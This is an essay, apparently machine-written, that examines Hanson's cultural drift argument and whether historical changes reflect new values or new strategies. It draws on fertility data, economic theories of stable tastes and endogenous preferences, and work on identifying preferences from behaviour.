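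This test needs many separate cultures. According to Hanson, hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, which are now merging into a single culture shared by the world's elites. The test also needs some cultures to fail, but with peace, wealth and medicine, they rarely do. Norms also change faster than before. The world economy has been doubling in less than twenty years, which keeps changing the conditions that norms have to suit, and people admire activists who win large changes in norms for reasons unrelated to the culture's survival. Hanson concludes that norms must be drifting away from whatever would keep the culture going.

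A toy calculation shows why these conditions matter together. Suppose a culture's norms move *m* units in a random direction each generation, and selection then removes a share *s* of the distance between the norms and the best ones for survival. If *m* is counted after that correction, the typical distance settles at

*m* / √(1 − (1 − *s*)²)

With *m* at 1 and *s* at 0.2, the norms typically end up about 1.7 units from the best ones. If selection is ten times weaker (*s* = 0.02), the distance grows to about 5 units, and if norms also change twice as fast, to about 10. Nobody has measured *m* or *s* for a real culture, so the formula can show only that Hanson's reasoning is coherent.

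Hanson's claim about the number of cultures has some support. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, estimate that at the current rate 90% of languages will be extinct or moribund by the end of the century. But people can give up a language and keep their parents' views about marriage, and speakers of the same language can hold very different values. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) compared four decades of World Values Survey data and found that countries had moved further apart in their values, especially on tolerance and self-expression. Rich Western countries had moved furthest from the rest. This is hard to reconcile with a single world culture, unless Hanson means only the elites, whom national surveys hardly capture.

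### The example of fertility

Hanson's clearest example is the falling birth rate. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself, and many countries are now far below that. At 1.4 children per woman, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, and the tenth generation is less than 3% of the first. Hanson says that the Amish and Mennonites, religious communities with large families, are doubling every twenty years. If the roughly 400,000 Amish in North America kept doubling at that rate, there would be about 400 million of them in two centuries.

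Hanson expects humanity to survive, but he thinks the population will shrink, innovation will stop within 50 to 100 years, and the descendants of groups like the Amish and the Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) will build a new civilisation over the following centuries. His claim about innovation relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones in which new ideas come from people. If every generation has two-thirds as many researchers as the last, all future generations together will have only twice as many researchers as the present one.

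Jones wrote that his results were not a forecast. Boyd thinks that scientific institutions have made innovation depend less on the number of people than it did in a village, and Richerson adds that formal education gives each person far more to work with. Hanson replied that Boyd probably didn't know the relevant economics. He granted that cheap human-level artificial intelligence could replace the missing workers if it arrived in time, but he doubted that it would. The forecast about the Amish is also uncertain. A commenter on Hanson's talk suggested that as the Amish grow in number, some may become liberal and leave, which would add people to the culture the Amish were expected to replace.

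Fertility can also fall without a change in values. Children cost more when they need years of schooling and when their mothers could be earning wages, and parents who expect every child to survive don't need to have extra children in case some die. For these reasons, a couple who want exactly what their great-grandparents wanted might have two children instead of six. Tomas Sobotka and Éva Beaujouan (2014) found that people across Europe had named about two children as the ideal for decades, while actual birth rates were mostly lower. People may only have been repeating a convention, but their answers give little support to the idea that Europeans have stopped wanting children.

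### Drift or selection?

In biology, drift means change without selection, as when a gene variant becomes common by luck. A blogger who had criticised Hanson in *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) also replied to him on fertility, arguing that birth rates fell because selection favoured spreading ideas over having children. Time and money spent on learning and spreading ideas can't be spent on raising children. When most people learned from their parents, an idea that led to childlessness died with those who held it. Now people learn mostly from peers, so the same idea can spread even if those who hold it have no children.

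A preference for small families becomes rarer if daughters learn it only from their mothers, as in the example of nineteenth-century Italy, but it can persist if fairly few children from other families adopt it. Suppose couples who follow a small-family norm have two children, both of whom keep the norm, and all other couples have four. If 10% of couples follow the norm, that share stays the same when 5% of the children from large families adopt it. If half of all couples follow it, 25% of those children have to adopt it. In general, the norm keeps its share if children from large families adopt it half as often as they would by copying an adult at random.

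Richerson and colleagues had accepted in 2002 that copying peers could favour "selfish memes", which spread although they harm the people who adopt them. The blogger gave no data, but some evidence suggests that ideas about family size do spread outside the family. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied the arrival of the Globo television network in different parts of Brazil. Its soap operas mostly showed women with one child or none. Women in areas that received the signal had fewer children, an effect about as large as that of 1.6 extra years of schooling. The soap operas may have changed what these women wanted, or only shown them that a small family was possible and respectable.

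If the blogger is right, "drift" is a misleading word for Hanson to use, at least for biologists. Mathematicians also use it for a steady push in one direction, which is closer to what he needs. But the correction gives him more reason to worry, because random steps partly cancel out and steady ones don't. In the toy calculation, if every step of 1 unit goes in the same direction, the distance settles at *m*/*s*, which is 5 units when *s* is 0.2 and 50 units when it is 0.02. Hanson's conclusion depends on whether the norms that spread within a culture through argument and admiration also tend to keep the culture alive. He sees no reason why they should, but nobody has shown that he is right.

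There is an old argument that the values that spread should be adaptive. If learned behaviour tended to reduce people's fitness, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity to learn from others, so learned behaviour must tend to raise fitness. Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, attributes this argument to sociobiologists, who study the biological basis of social behaviour, and presents a model that undermines it. Some individuals in the model find out for themselves what works, while others copy. Copying takes less effort, so copiers increase until so many of them are following outdated examples that they do no better than the rest. Nunn's model of traditionalists works in the same way. With the earlier figures, a person who checks for herself gains 10 but loses 4 to the effort of checking, which leaves 6. Once the share of traditionalists stops changing,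 they also average 6, which is what everyone would get if nobody copied. Selection can therefore maintain a capacity for culture that brings no average benefit.

### Maladaptive by what standard?

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* asks from whose perspective the decline is a problem. If liberal societies have too few children and the Amish replace them, selection between cultures is working as Hanson says it should. Hanson asks people to look at their culture from the outside, but the losses he lists, such as liberality and several centuries of innovation, matter mainly to people inside it.

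In what appears to be his reply, Hanson accepted most of this. He said that people value things about their culture that would be lost if a very different one replaced it, just as Romans who loved Roman culture had reason to prevent its replacement by a Christian one. The outside view helps them see the danger. He added that the fall of a culture this widespread would probably do damage everywhere. This is reasonable, but it changes what "maladaptive" means. A norm is now bad because it threatens things that people currently care about, rather than because it lowers the number of descendants, so someone who cares about other things needn't agree that it is bad.

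The standards can conflict. A couple who stop at one child may have the life they want while leaving fewer copies of their genes than their neighbours. Their way of life can also last for centuries if other people's children keep adopting it. For long periods before 1800, more people died in London than were born there, but the city grew because young people kept arriving from the countryside and becoming Londoners. Hanson would answer that a culture shared by the whole world has no outsiders left to recruit, except perhaps the Amish.

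## Whose strategy is it?

A chess player who switches from attacking to defending has changed only her strategy, because she still wants to win. A change is one of strategy only if someone or something has the strategy and some goal stays fixed while the means change. The commenter who answered Goetz expected memetic strategies to replace genetic ones but named no goal that the two kinds share.

In everyday use, the end a strategy serves belongs to a person. In *Can We Change Values?*, an episode of their podcast *Minds Almost Meeting*, Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discuss someone whose many clothes leave her little space in her room. Hanson calls owning many clothes a strategy, and says people choose strategies based on their values and the facts. Callard points out that the owner still has to decide whether clothes or space matters more to her. If she appeals to a higher value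 to decide, she takes that value for granted. So it can be hard to name the fixed end even for one person.

Biologists can call a behavior a strategy without assuming that anyone has a goal. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in other birds' nests follows a strategy in this sense because the habit results in more cuckoos, whatever the cuckoo wants.

### Function and motive

Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, distinguish ultimate explanations of why a behaviour exists from proximate explanations of how it works. *The Last Word On Ultimate Explanations?* repeats their example of crying babies. The ultimate explanation is that crying signals a baby's needs, and the proximate explanation is that this baby is cold or hungry. Both are true, and the baby has no plan to improve its chances of survival.

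Scott-Phillips and colleagues think that researchers on human cooperation and culture often confuse ultimate and proximate explanations. A web summary with the same title as their paper, *Evolutionary Theory and the Ultimate–Proximate Distinction in the Human Behavioral Sciences*, mentions strong reciprocity, an idea that the economist Ernst Fehr and others developed. Strong reciprocators reward people who cooperate and punish those who cheat, even when doing so leaves them worse off. This describes how people behave and perhaps what motivates them, but doesn't explain why a habit that can leave them worse off would have spread.

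Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping the term "ultimate cause" because biologists use it both for historical causes, as opposed to immediate ones, and for adaptive function, as opposed to mechanism. Cattle theft, for example, may explain how the Southern code of honour began, but not what keeps it going now. It is clearer to speak of a behaviour's function, meaning the effects that made it spread, and of a person's motive, meaning what she wants when she acts.

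### Genes, memes, groups and persons

A childless village schoolteacher in France in 1890 might teach 200 pupils to love the country as she does. Her devotion would not help spread her genes unless she also helped her relatives. It would give patriotism, considered as a meme, 200 new carriers, and give the French state 200 citizens who might one day fight for it. For the teacher herself, the devotion may not be a strategy, because she may love France for its own sake and not as a means to something else she wants.

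A gene has no aims, and when biologists speak of its strategy, they measure success by how many copies of it there are in later generations. By that standard, everything a person loves is a means, as Goetz concluded in another forum exchange. He argued that the human system optimises reproductive success, so everything people consciously value is instrumental. His opponent replied that values are instrumental only from an evolutionary point of view, and listed things people do that don't maximise their offspring, such as eating sugar, using birth control and staying loyal to a fiancée. Goetz was describing a function, while his opponent was describing motives, which are what matter for value drift.

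Goetz himself had reasons to doubt that function tells us what people value. In *Ethics is not geometry*, he observes that sex has the function of producing children, yet few of us think that a couple using contraception have made a mistake. We go by what they want. But if we always do that, a craving for sugar is also a true human value, even where it ruins people's health, and so is a fear of snakes in a world where all the snakes are friendly robots. Goetz concludes that there is no principled way to separate values from errors. The sugar case seems less hopeless than that, because someone who craves sugar may also want to be healthy and wish the craving would go away. We can describe this conflict between her wants without mentioning what sugar did for her ancestors.

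Memes have a different fixed standard, the number of minds that hold them. Dawkins asked what gives the idea of a god its survival value, by which he meant value for a meme in a meme pool. His answer was its psychological appeal, since it offers plausible answers to troubling questions and consoles people for injustice. Believers may get real comfort from the idea, but it would spread just as well if the comfort were false. A meme can also include a value. For example, a creed that leads believers to care about converting others, for the converts' own good, will tend to gain more believers.

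The usual standard for a group's strategy is whether the group lasts, grows or attracts imitators. But some groups have leaders who plan, and one person's strategy can be to give other people new values. The ministers who put patriotic lessons into French schools had a deliberate strategy, as a chess player does, and it worked by changing what children cared about.

### Rebelling against genes and memes

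The psychologist Keith Stanovich discusses conflicts between these standards in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). The jacket text reproduced in *Stanovich, ‘The Robot’s Rebellion’ (mini-review)* presents humans as hosts for two replicators, genes and memes, that can spread without serving the host's interests. Stanovich thinks that quick, reflexive thinking dominates much of what people do, and that slower reasoning can help them work out goals of their own. For example, a man who feels an urge to avenge an insult can ask whether he wants to be someone who acts on it, and whether he wants to live by the code of honour that requires revenge.

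Stanovich knew that nobody can do this from outside all culture, because people learn from others to question their beliefs. He compared the task to repairing a ship at sea, where sailors stand on some planks while they replace others. One of his rules for judging memes was to be wary of any that discourage people from examining them.

Commenters under the mini-review were unconvinced. One objected that a person's desires are a jumble from genes, memes, germs, chance and manipulation by other people, and saw no reason to side with them. Another asked how anyone could know that she had escaped, rather than just using her higher-order desires as a more sophisticated way to spread her genes and memes. A third answered that it might not matter.

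The first objection would disqualify every value, since all values have causes outside the person who holds them. The question about escape again confuses function with motive. A woman who thinks hard and decides to devote herself to her sister's children has not failed at anything she was trying to do, even though her choice spreads her genes.

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson says that selection favours brains whose habits have roughly the same effects, in the environments where they evolved, as a desire for many descendants. Humans now produce those effects through a mess of desires that they poorly understand. But circumstances keep changing, and Hanson expects a simple, explicit desire for descendants to cope with change better. He predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants would know that they value having more descendants and would treat everything else as a means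 to that end. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

If he is right, the standard for genes would stay the same, but nearly everything people now value for its own sake would become a means to something else. Love for a cousin, for example, would become an investment. That would be an enormous change in values, even though in evolutionary terms one strategy would only have replaced another.

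The prediction is uncertain. Hanson says it holds only if selection continues, and he grants that in some stable situations maximising reproduction may also serve other values. He also warns against counting the spread of a single habit as success. If a woman makes the colour purple popular, but the other traits that led her to promote it die out, purple will probably decline too. It need not decline if the whole set of traits can keep recruiting outsiders, as London did.

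### Does the reply survive?

The commenter inferred from this replacement of strategies that talk of values and parameters may not make much sense. This does not follow, even if the premise is true. If a forager loves her cousins for their own sake, and her distant descendant barely knows his cousins and loves France for its own sake, their values differ, and the change in values came about through the replacement of the genetic strategy with the memetic one.

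The inference would work if the forager had loved her cousins as a means of spreading her genes, and her descendant loved France as a better means to the same goal, but almost nobody has that goal. One could describe history purely in terms of which genes and memes spread, without mentioning values, but that would not answer the question about people's values.

Genes and memes each seem to shape both values and parameters. The commenter had also wondered whether one supplies the values and the other the parameters, but genes may supply both a concern for companions (a value) and a tendency to favour those nearby (a parameter). Similarly, a school can teach a child to love a nation (a value) or only to count more people as her own (a parameter).

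A better way to defend the idea that only strategies changed is to argue that people have always wanted the same things.

### The case for stable tastes

The economists' classic statement of this view is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) by George Stigler and Gary Becker. The Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker suggest that this is because tastes, like the Rocky Mountains, are the same for everyone and will still be there next year, whereas people usually take the phrase to mean that tastes differ and nobody can argue them away. On Stigler and Becker's view, an economist who sees behaviour change should look for changes in prices, incomes, knowledge or skills.

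In their theory, what people ultimately want are things they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. Nobody can buy the enjoyment of music. A listener makes it by spending time *t* with the skill *S* that she has built up so far:

*M* = *f*(*t*, *S*)

Here *M* is the amount of enjoyment. Suppose an hour of her time is worth $20. As a beginner she gets one unit of enjoyment from an hour of Bach, so a unit costs her $20. After years of listening she gets four units an hour, so each costs $5. She listens more because enjoyment has become cheaper, although her taste for it hasn't changed. Stigler and Becker also treat some of her early listening as an investment in later enjoyment.

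The same reasoning applies to trust. Suppose a trader would gain $3 more from a deal with a stranger than from one with her cousin, but one stranger in ten cheats her out of $50. Cheating then costs her an average of $5 per deal with a stranger, so she sticks with her cousin. If courts and reputations cut cheating to one deal in a hundred, the average loss falls to 50 cents and she trades with strangers. She may also get better at judging strangers with practice. The forager and the city dweller could want the same security, company and food but face different risks in getting them from strangers.

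Stigler and Becker explain custom in a similar way. Making decisions takes time and information, so habit is often sensible. In their example, a shopper finds the cheapest seller and then keeps buying there, though the price she pays creeps up relative to the best available. If a search costs her *C*, the price is *p* and it creeps up at rate *δ* with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is

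*r* = √(2*C* / (*δp*))

With *C* at $5, *p* at $10 and *δ* at 1%, she should buy ten times before searching again. If the internet cuts the cost of a search to $1.25, she should search again after five purchases. Customers could then seem less loyal without any change in how they feel about their shopkeepers.

This also gives another reason why the young adopt new ways faster than the old. Older people have skills that suit the old conditions and fewer years in which to benefit from learning new ones. Inglehart's generations could differ partly for this reason rather than because childhood fixed different priorities. Stigler and Becker say that consistently assuming stable preferences implies no time preference at all, so their theory would have no place for someone who cares less about later years simply because they are later. Discounting would then be neither a value nor a setting, and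 economists would have to explain apparent impatience in some other way.

Stigler and Becker acknowledge that their thesis cannot be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness. The editor who handled the paper for the *American Economic Review* told Becker that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to yield refutable hypotheses. That is a serious problem for using the thesis here. If a pupil of the French schoolteacher dies for France, a defender can say that he had always wanted belonging and that school had taught him to get it from his country. The defender could give the same explanation if he had died for his religion or his football club.

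How stable tastes look also depends on how abstractly we describe them. In the 2011 thread, one participant imagined someone who loves collecting paperclips this year and finds it boring the next. Another replied that the collector had valued fun all along and had only learned that paperclips no longer provide it. In the discussion of Stanovich, one commenter similarly held that a taste for ice cream is a learned way of getting things people are born wanting, such as fat and sugar. The other side suggested replacing someone's ice cream with lard and sugar, which a person who wanted only what the ice cream contains should not mind. This is a good reply, though a defender can add texture and variety to the list of inborn wants.

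### Preferences that experience makes

The economist Samuel Bowles, who worked on the simulation of altruism and war, takes the opposite view, arguing in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets and other institutions change people as well as their opportunities. Preferences are endogenous when experience durably changes what a person would choose in the same situation, and new beliefs or abilities don't explain the change. A woman who wears a coat in winter is only responding to the weather, but if years in a competitive job have made her competitive with her friends, Bowles would suspect that her preferences have changed.

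One of his sources is research by the sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler, who interviewed American men in 1964 and reinterviewed some of them ten years later. Men whose jobs let them make their own decisions came to value self-direction more in the rest of their lives. The influence seemed to run both ways, since men with an independent outlook also moved into such jobs. Kohn had already found that fathers with more independent jobs tended to want children who thought for themselves, while fathers who were closely supervised at work put more weight on obedience.

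Stigler and Becker could answer that a supervised father teaches obedience because he expects his son to have a boss too, and that he is passing on skills he has invested in. This may well explain what the father does, but it does not settle what happens to the son. Bowles also draws on a 1959 comparison by Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon, who found that societies living from herds or stored crops tended to press children to be obedient and responsible, while hunting and fishing societies tended to encourage self-reliance. A family that herds carelessly can lose its food for the year, so parents had good practical reasons to teach obedience, but a child who grows up believing that obedience is right may have none of those reasons in mind.

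Stigler and Becker are most useful as a warning that a researcher who explains every new behaviour by a new taste will miss simpler explanations. Some of the apparent growth in trust, for example, surely comes from courts and payment cards. Bowles better explains why people carry a habit of mind into places where it brings them no benefit. Neither his studies nor their theory can show how much of a change as large as the growth of impersonal trust comes from tastes and how much from prices.

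### New beliefs or a new response to them

One participant in the LessWrong discussions made the dispute more exact by proposing to split value drift into changes in people's beliefs about logical and empirical questions, and changes in the mapping from possible beliefs to the values they imply. The mapping also includes what a person would care about if she held different beliefs.

Suppose a villager gives some weight to a stranger's welfare, on a scale where a close friend's counts as 1. She thinks most strangers are dishonest and gives them 0.1, but would give them 0.3 if she thought them honest. Her granddaughter thinks they are honest and gives them 0.5, but would give them 0.2 if she thought them dishonest. The weight has risen by 0.4. If we change the grandmother's beliefs first, her weight rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the change in the mapping from beliefs to weights accounts for the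 other 0.2. If we change the mapping first, it accounts for only 0.1 and beliefs account for 0.3. The shares depend on the order because believing that strangers are honest adds 0.3 to the granddaughter's weight but only 0.2 to her grandmother's.

Stigler and Becker would expect the mapping to stay the same after we allowed for skills and prices, while Bowles would expect it to change. The proposal does not show whether the part of the change that beliefs don't explain is a new value or a new setting on an old one. Someone must also decide what counts as an empirical belief. "Strangers are honest" clearly counts, but "Strangers are my people" may just express the granddaughter's concern for them, even though it looks like a belief.

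### Values that are worth showing

Wei Dai suggested why the mapping might change quickly. After reading Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who had argued with Turner about heritability, he came to think that many apparent values come from people's need to signal virtue. It's much easier to seem to care about something if you really do. But the values worth displaying can change fast, because people respond to one another's displays. Adults then change their values, and the next generation, whose values are more malleable, grows up with values different from its parents'. Wei Dai doubted that "value drift" was a good name for something so rapid.

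Stigler and Becker's account of fashion begins similarly. They say people want social distinction and can get it from clothes, a prestigious job or gifts to approved charities. Distinction is scarce, so one person's gain is largely another's loss. If distinction depended only on how a person's gifts compared with her neighbours', nobody would gain any when everyone went from giving $100 a year to giving $200. But a person who kept giving $100 while her neighbours gave $200 would lose some. So people may feel forced to follow a new fashion in charity even though nobody's taste for distinction has changed.

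In Stigler and Becker's account, a donor gives to gain distinction, while in Wei Dai's she cares about the people she helps. This second donor's concern serves her reputation and may have arisen because it does, but she would be sincerely offended to hear that she gives to impress her friends. If a different cause became admirable and she came to care about that one instead, her values would have changed, even though her need for a good reputation had not.

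Wei Dai gave no evidence for how many values arise in this way, and said that he didn't fully understand why the rewards for particular virtues change. People who practise a forbidden religion in secret are a difficult case for the theory because they would lose by displaying their values to the public, though they may still be showing their loyalty to one another. The theory is more persuasive for opinions that people can hold with little sacrifice and that everyone in their social circle can see.

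### When means become ends

All these arguments depend on telling means from ends, but Goetz wrote in the 2011 thread that the distinction between a value and an instrumental value was "probably bankrupt". He argued that people do not start with a set of ultimate values and add whatever instrumental ones they need, just as they do not learn a language by learning some fundamental words and defining the rest from them. *Ethics is not geometry* compares values to a geometry, in which mathematicians can choose different statements as axioms and derive the others. If values support one another in a network, calling some of them the foundation may be arbitrary.

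Another participant answered that humans want warmth, sweetness and freedom from pain for their own sake, but want money and qualifications for what they can get with them. The difference matters most to someone who plans to change herself, because she can safely give up a means once she has a better one. Others thought the distinction was sound but hard to apply. One of them said it isn't always clear whether a person values justice for its own sake or uses it as a rule of thumb for getting other things.

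Even if Goetz is right about how values arise, the distinction can still hold. Calling honesty instrumental means that a person would stop wanting it if it no longer brought her anything, however she came to want it. His network is a better objection, because a person may want honesty partly for its own sake and partly for the trade it brings, but the distinction can still survive as a matter of degree. *Dumb Dichotomies in Ethics, part 2* is milder than Goetz, since it tries to dissolve the distinction only in part and grants that it is often useful.

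In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described how a strategy can become a want, which he called the functional autonomy of motives. In his example, a boy goes to sea to earn a living. Years later he is a wealthy banker, but he longs for the sea more than ever. The longing no longer depends on the wage that first attached him to it. John Stuart Mill had already noticed that people first want money for what it buys, and sometimes end up wanting to possess it without spending it.

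Critics asked why some means become ends and others do not. A retired clerk, for example, may miss the office but rarely misses the alarm clock. Allport's term names the change without explaining it, though one possible mechanism is conditioned reinforcement, the process that made rats press a lever for a mere cue. The critics also suspected that some hidden reward remains, so that the banker may really be longing for his youth.

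Suppose a regular customer overpays a shopkeeper by $20 without noticing. He will bring her $1,800 in profit over the next five years. If there is a 2% chance that he will find out and never come back, keeping the money would cost her $36 on average, so she returns it. She tells her son never to keep a customer's money, but doesn't explain the sums. The son grows up and opens a shop at a motorway service station, where nobody comes twice. Customers there overpay by $20 about twice a month. He runs out to the car park to return the money, which costs him $480 a year.

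The son might have inherited an outdated belief that honesty pays, like the traditionalists in Nunn's model. But if he knows exactly what it costs him and would feel ashamed to stop, he holds honesty as a value, even though it was a strategy for his mother. He has not gone through the change that Allport described, because he never wanted honesty for the profit, and the means became an end between the generations. If his mother still ran after customers in her last week before retirement, honesty may have become an end for her too.

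*Contra hard moral anti-realism* offers a way to deny this. On its account, values begin as rules of thumb that reliably make experience better in the long run, and people then mistake the rules for ends. Someone who thinks she values anything besides the quality of experience may really value a means to it. The son's honesty would still be a means, though he had forgotten that. This is a reasonable account of where his honesty came from, but it does not describe what he wants now, since he stays honest knowing that it makes his own life slightly worse, and he isn't trying to improve anyone's mood. As long as he worked in his mother's shop, though, he would have returned the same money to the same customers as she did.

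## Can a change of values be told from a change of strategy?

The shopkeeper's son could show that his honesty was more than a strategy because he went to work where honesty didn't benefit him. Most historical changes provide no such test, because people's circumstances, beliefs and wants change together.

### The disappearing parameter

Better evidence can't answer the objection from the 2011 thread that anyone can fold the setting *p* into a person's values, writing *F*(*U*) instead of *f*(*p*, *U*). Suppose a woman ranks outcomes by

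her own gain + *w* × the stranger's gain

and *w* rises from 0.2 to 0.8. We can say that her values stayed the same while a parameter changed, or that she replaced one set of values with another. Both descriptions predict exactly the same choices.

Even the choice of parameter is partly arbitrary. She would make the same choices if the stranger's gain still counted at 0.2 but her own counted at 0.25 instead of 1, because only the ratio matters. So we could say that she cares more about strangers or less about herself.

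The parameter becomes meaningful again if we assume that *f* keeps the same form across many choices and only *p* varies. If a single weight on strangers has risen, the woman should give them more, cheat them less and accept higher taxes to help them, each by the amount the new weight implies. If she gives more but cheats as readily as before, one number can't describe the change. How she treats her cousins can help show whether she cares more about strangers or less about herself. If she now cares less about herself, she should be more generous to her cousins too, as long as her concern for them hasn't changed.

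On this assumption, the clearest line between a new value and a new setting is at zero. If the weight a woman gives to strangers rises from 0 to 0.2, she has begun to want something for its own sake that she didn't care about before. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.8, she wants the same thing more. But a rise from 0 to 0.01 would count as a new value even though it would hardly ever affect what she does, while a rise from 0.2 to 0.8 would not, even though it could greatly change how she lives.

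### Two reasons to help a stranger

Suppose the woman can give up 3 units so that a stranger gains 5. With a weight of 0.2, his gain is worth 1 to her, so she refuses. If that parameter rises to 0.8, his gain is worth 4 and she gives. But she would also give after a change of strategy alone, if the weight stayed at 0.2 and she came to expect a return of 3, since 1 + 3 is also 4. (If the return comes out of the stranger's gain, he keeps only 2 and her total is 3.4, still more than the 3 she gives up.)

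A researcher can separate the two cases by offering her the same choice once and anonymously, as in the dictator game, so that nobody can repay her. She will still give if her weight is 0.8 and refuse if it is 0.2.

This test assumes that she believes the promise of anonymity, doesn't expect a reward from God, and adjusts to the unusual situation. Someone who has always lived among people who return favours may give out of habit, as drivers may slow down for a speed camera they know is broken.

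She may also give because she would feel guilty if she refused. Suppose her weight on the stranger's gain is still 0.2, but avoiding the guilt is worth 2.5 to her. Giving is then worth 3.5 to her, which is more than it costs. The researcher can test for this by reducing the stranger's gain from 5 to 3. A woman with a weight of 0.8 now refuses, because his gain is worth only 2.4 to her. The woman who wants to avoid guilt still gives, because giving is worth 0.6 + 2.5 = 3.1 to her. However, if her guilt grew by 0.6 for each unit of gain she denied him, she would choose exactly as if her weight were 0.8. No version of this game could then show whether she gave because she cared about the stranger or because she wanted to avoid guilt.

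### What choices leave open

Trust and concern can also be hard to separate. Suppose a woman cares about strangers only if they are honest, and can help a stranger gain 5 units by giving up some of her own. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that he is honest, and gives honest strangers a weight of 0.3, helping him is worth 0.8 × 0.3 × 5, or 1.2, to her. If she thinks the chance is only 30% but gives honest strangers a weight of 0.8, helping him is also worth 1.2. She would make the same decision in both cases, however much she had to give up.

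Economists call utility state-dependent when what an outcome is worth to a person depends on the state of the world, such as whether a stranger is honest. If we raise the probability of one state and reduce the worth of everything that happens in it by the same factor, the person's choices stay the same. A rise in kindness to strangers could therefore mean that people believe more strangers are honest or that they care more about the honest ones.

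Betting can sometimes separate the two. If she will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the stranger is honest, she seems to think there is an 80% chance that he is. But this assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her whether he is honest or not. That is reasonable for a small bet on someone she will never meet, but much less so for a bet on whether her country will win a war, since she may need the money more if it loses.

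These examples all assume that she chooses sensibly, given what she wants and believes. Without that assumption, the problem is much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because a planner can produce the observed behaviour whatever she wants. Watching her for longer doesn't help, since the proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation.

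For example, a woman who keeps her money may want nothing at all and act as she does anyway. She may want to do exactly what she does at each moment, or she may want the opposite and fail every time. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, so we can't reject them as too complicated. A sensible explanation has to describe both what she wants and how she falls short of getting it, while the absurd ones add almost nothing to a description of what she does. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of similar complexity in which she wants the reverse. This part of the argument is less secure than the proof because it measures complexity by the length of a computer program, which depends on the programming language.

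Nobody thinks that a shopkeeper who returns money is trying to steal it and failing. Armstrong and Mindermann would say that we can rule this out only by making normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people want and how they reason. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must share many of these assumptions, but they may not share enough to settle a case like the shopkeeper's son. Someone who assumes that people pursue their own interests will call his honesty at the service station a mistake, while someone who takes his shame seriously will say that he values honesty. We can ask him, but his answer is also behaviour, so to interpret it we have to assume that he is sincere and knows what he values.

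Once we assume how people choose, we can work out what remains uncertain about their wants. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes that uncertainty as the set of changes we could make to a person's reward function without changing her behaviour. If the woman who can help a stranger always picks the option with the highest total, we can double her weights on herself and on him without affecting any choice, but doubling only one would change some choice. By offering her enough choices, we could find the ratio between the weights but never their absolute size. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also works out how far people can depart from the assumed way of choosing before our conclusions about their wants are wrong.

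The assumption can even settle Goetz's question about time discounting before anyone collects data. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that treats hyperbolic discounting, which leads people to reverse their preferences, as a planning bias. Another researcher could instead treat impatience as part of what people want. A woman who spends her savings at 30 would count as patient but bad at planning under the first approach, and as impatient but good at planning under the second.

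### Stable rankings and changing attention

*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) presents a model in which a person's preferences can change while something deeper stays fixed. Each option has properties, such as being cheap or healthy, and at any time she pays attention to only some of them. The deeper, fixed part is her ranking of combinations of properties, called a weighing relation. She prefers one option to another when the properties she is paying attention to in it rank higher.

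In their example, someone choosing a cake ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy" alone, then "sweet" alone, then neither. When she thinks about both properties, she prefers a healthy cake that isn't sweet to a sweet one that isn't healthy. When she thinks only about sweetness, she prefers the sweet one, though her ranking of the properties hasn't changed.

The forager and the city dweller could differ in the same way. Suppose both rank helping a stranger above saving a little money, but the forager lives where strangers are dangerous and never thinks about what they need, so she keeps her money. If something drew her attention to a stranger's hunger, she would help him without acquiring a new ranking. Dietrich and List's model suggests a way to classify changes as changes of value, parameter or strategy, though they don't do so themselves. A new ranking would be a change of values,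 a shift of attention would be more like a new parameter setting, and a new belief about which actions help strangers would change only her strategy.

Some behaviour would contradict Dietrich and List's model, which is an advantage over a theory that fits any behaviour. They prove that, under a fairly mild condition on which properties a person can attend to together, her preferences fit a stable ranking exactly when they obey two rules. She must be indifferent between options that don't differ in any property she is attending to. And if she begins to notice a property that neither option has, her preference between them must stay the same. Suppose she prefers a sweet cake to a plain one and then starts to think about health. If neither cake is healthy, she should still prefer the sweet one. If her preference changes, a shift of attention can't explain it.

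Dietrich and List describe a man fighting alcoholism who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the wine will tempt him once he is inside. He need not expect to learn anything new about wine there, so the example counts against the reply, which a defender of stable tastes might make, that every such change comes from new information.

However, nobody can observe attention directly, so researchers need a theory of which situations draw attention to which properties. The model is most useful when a change of situation brings back an old preference. If nothing ever made the forager think about strangers' needs, it would be pointless to insist that deep down she ranks them above money.

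The model also weakens the anonymous test. In Dietrich and List's *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), the properties that matter to someone can vary with the context and can include features of the context itself. A woman who helps a stranger in the street may be responding to his face and his obvious need. In an experiment, she sees only a sum of money and a code number, so she may keep the money even though her kindness in the street was sincere.

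### The forum's tests

Participants in the thread suggested several practical ways to recognise a value. Goetz proposed that anything mathematically wrong is an error. One critic replied that reversing a preference is an error only if reversals are bad in themselves, and Goetz answered, "Maybe. I need to think about that." The critic also said that a way of discounting isn't necessarily part of our values just because it isn't an error.

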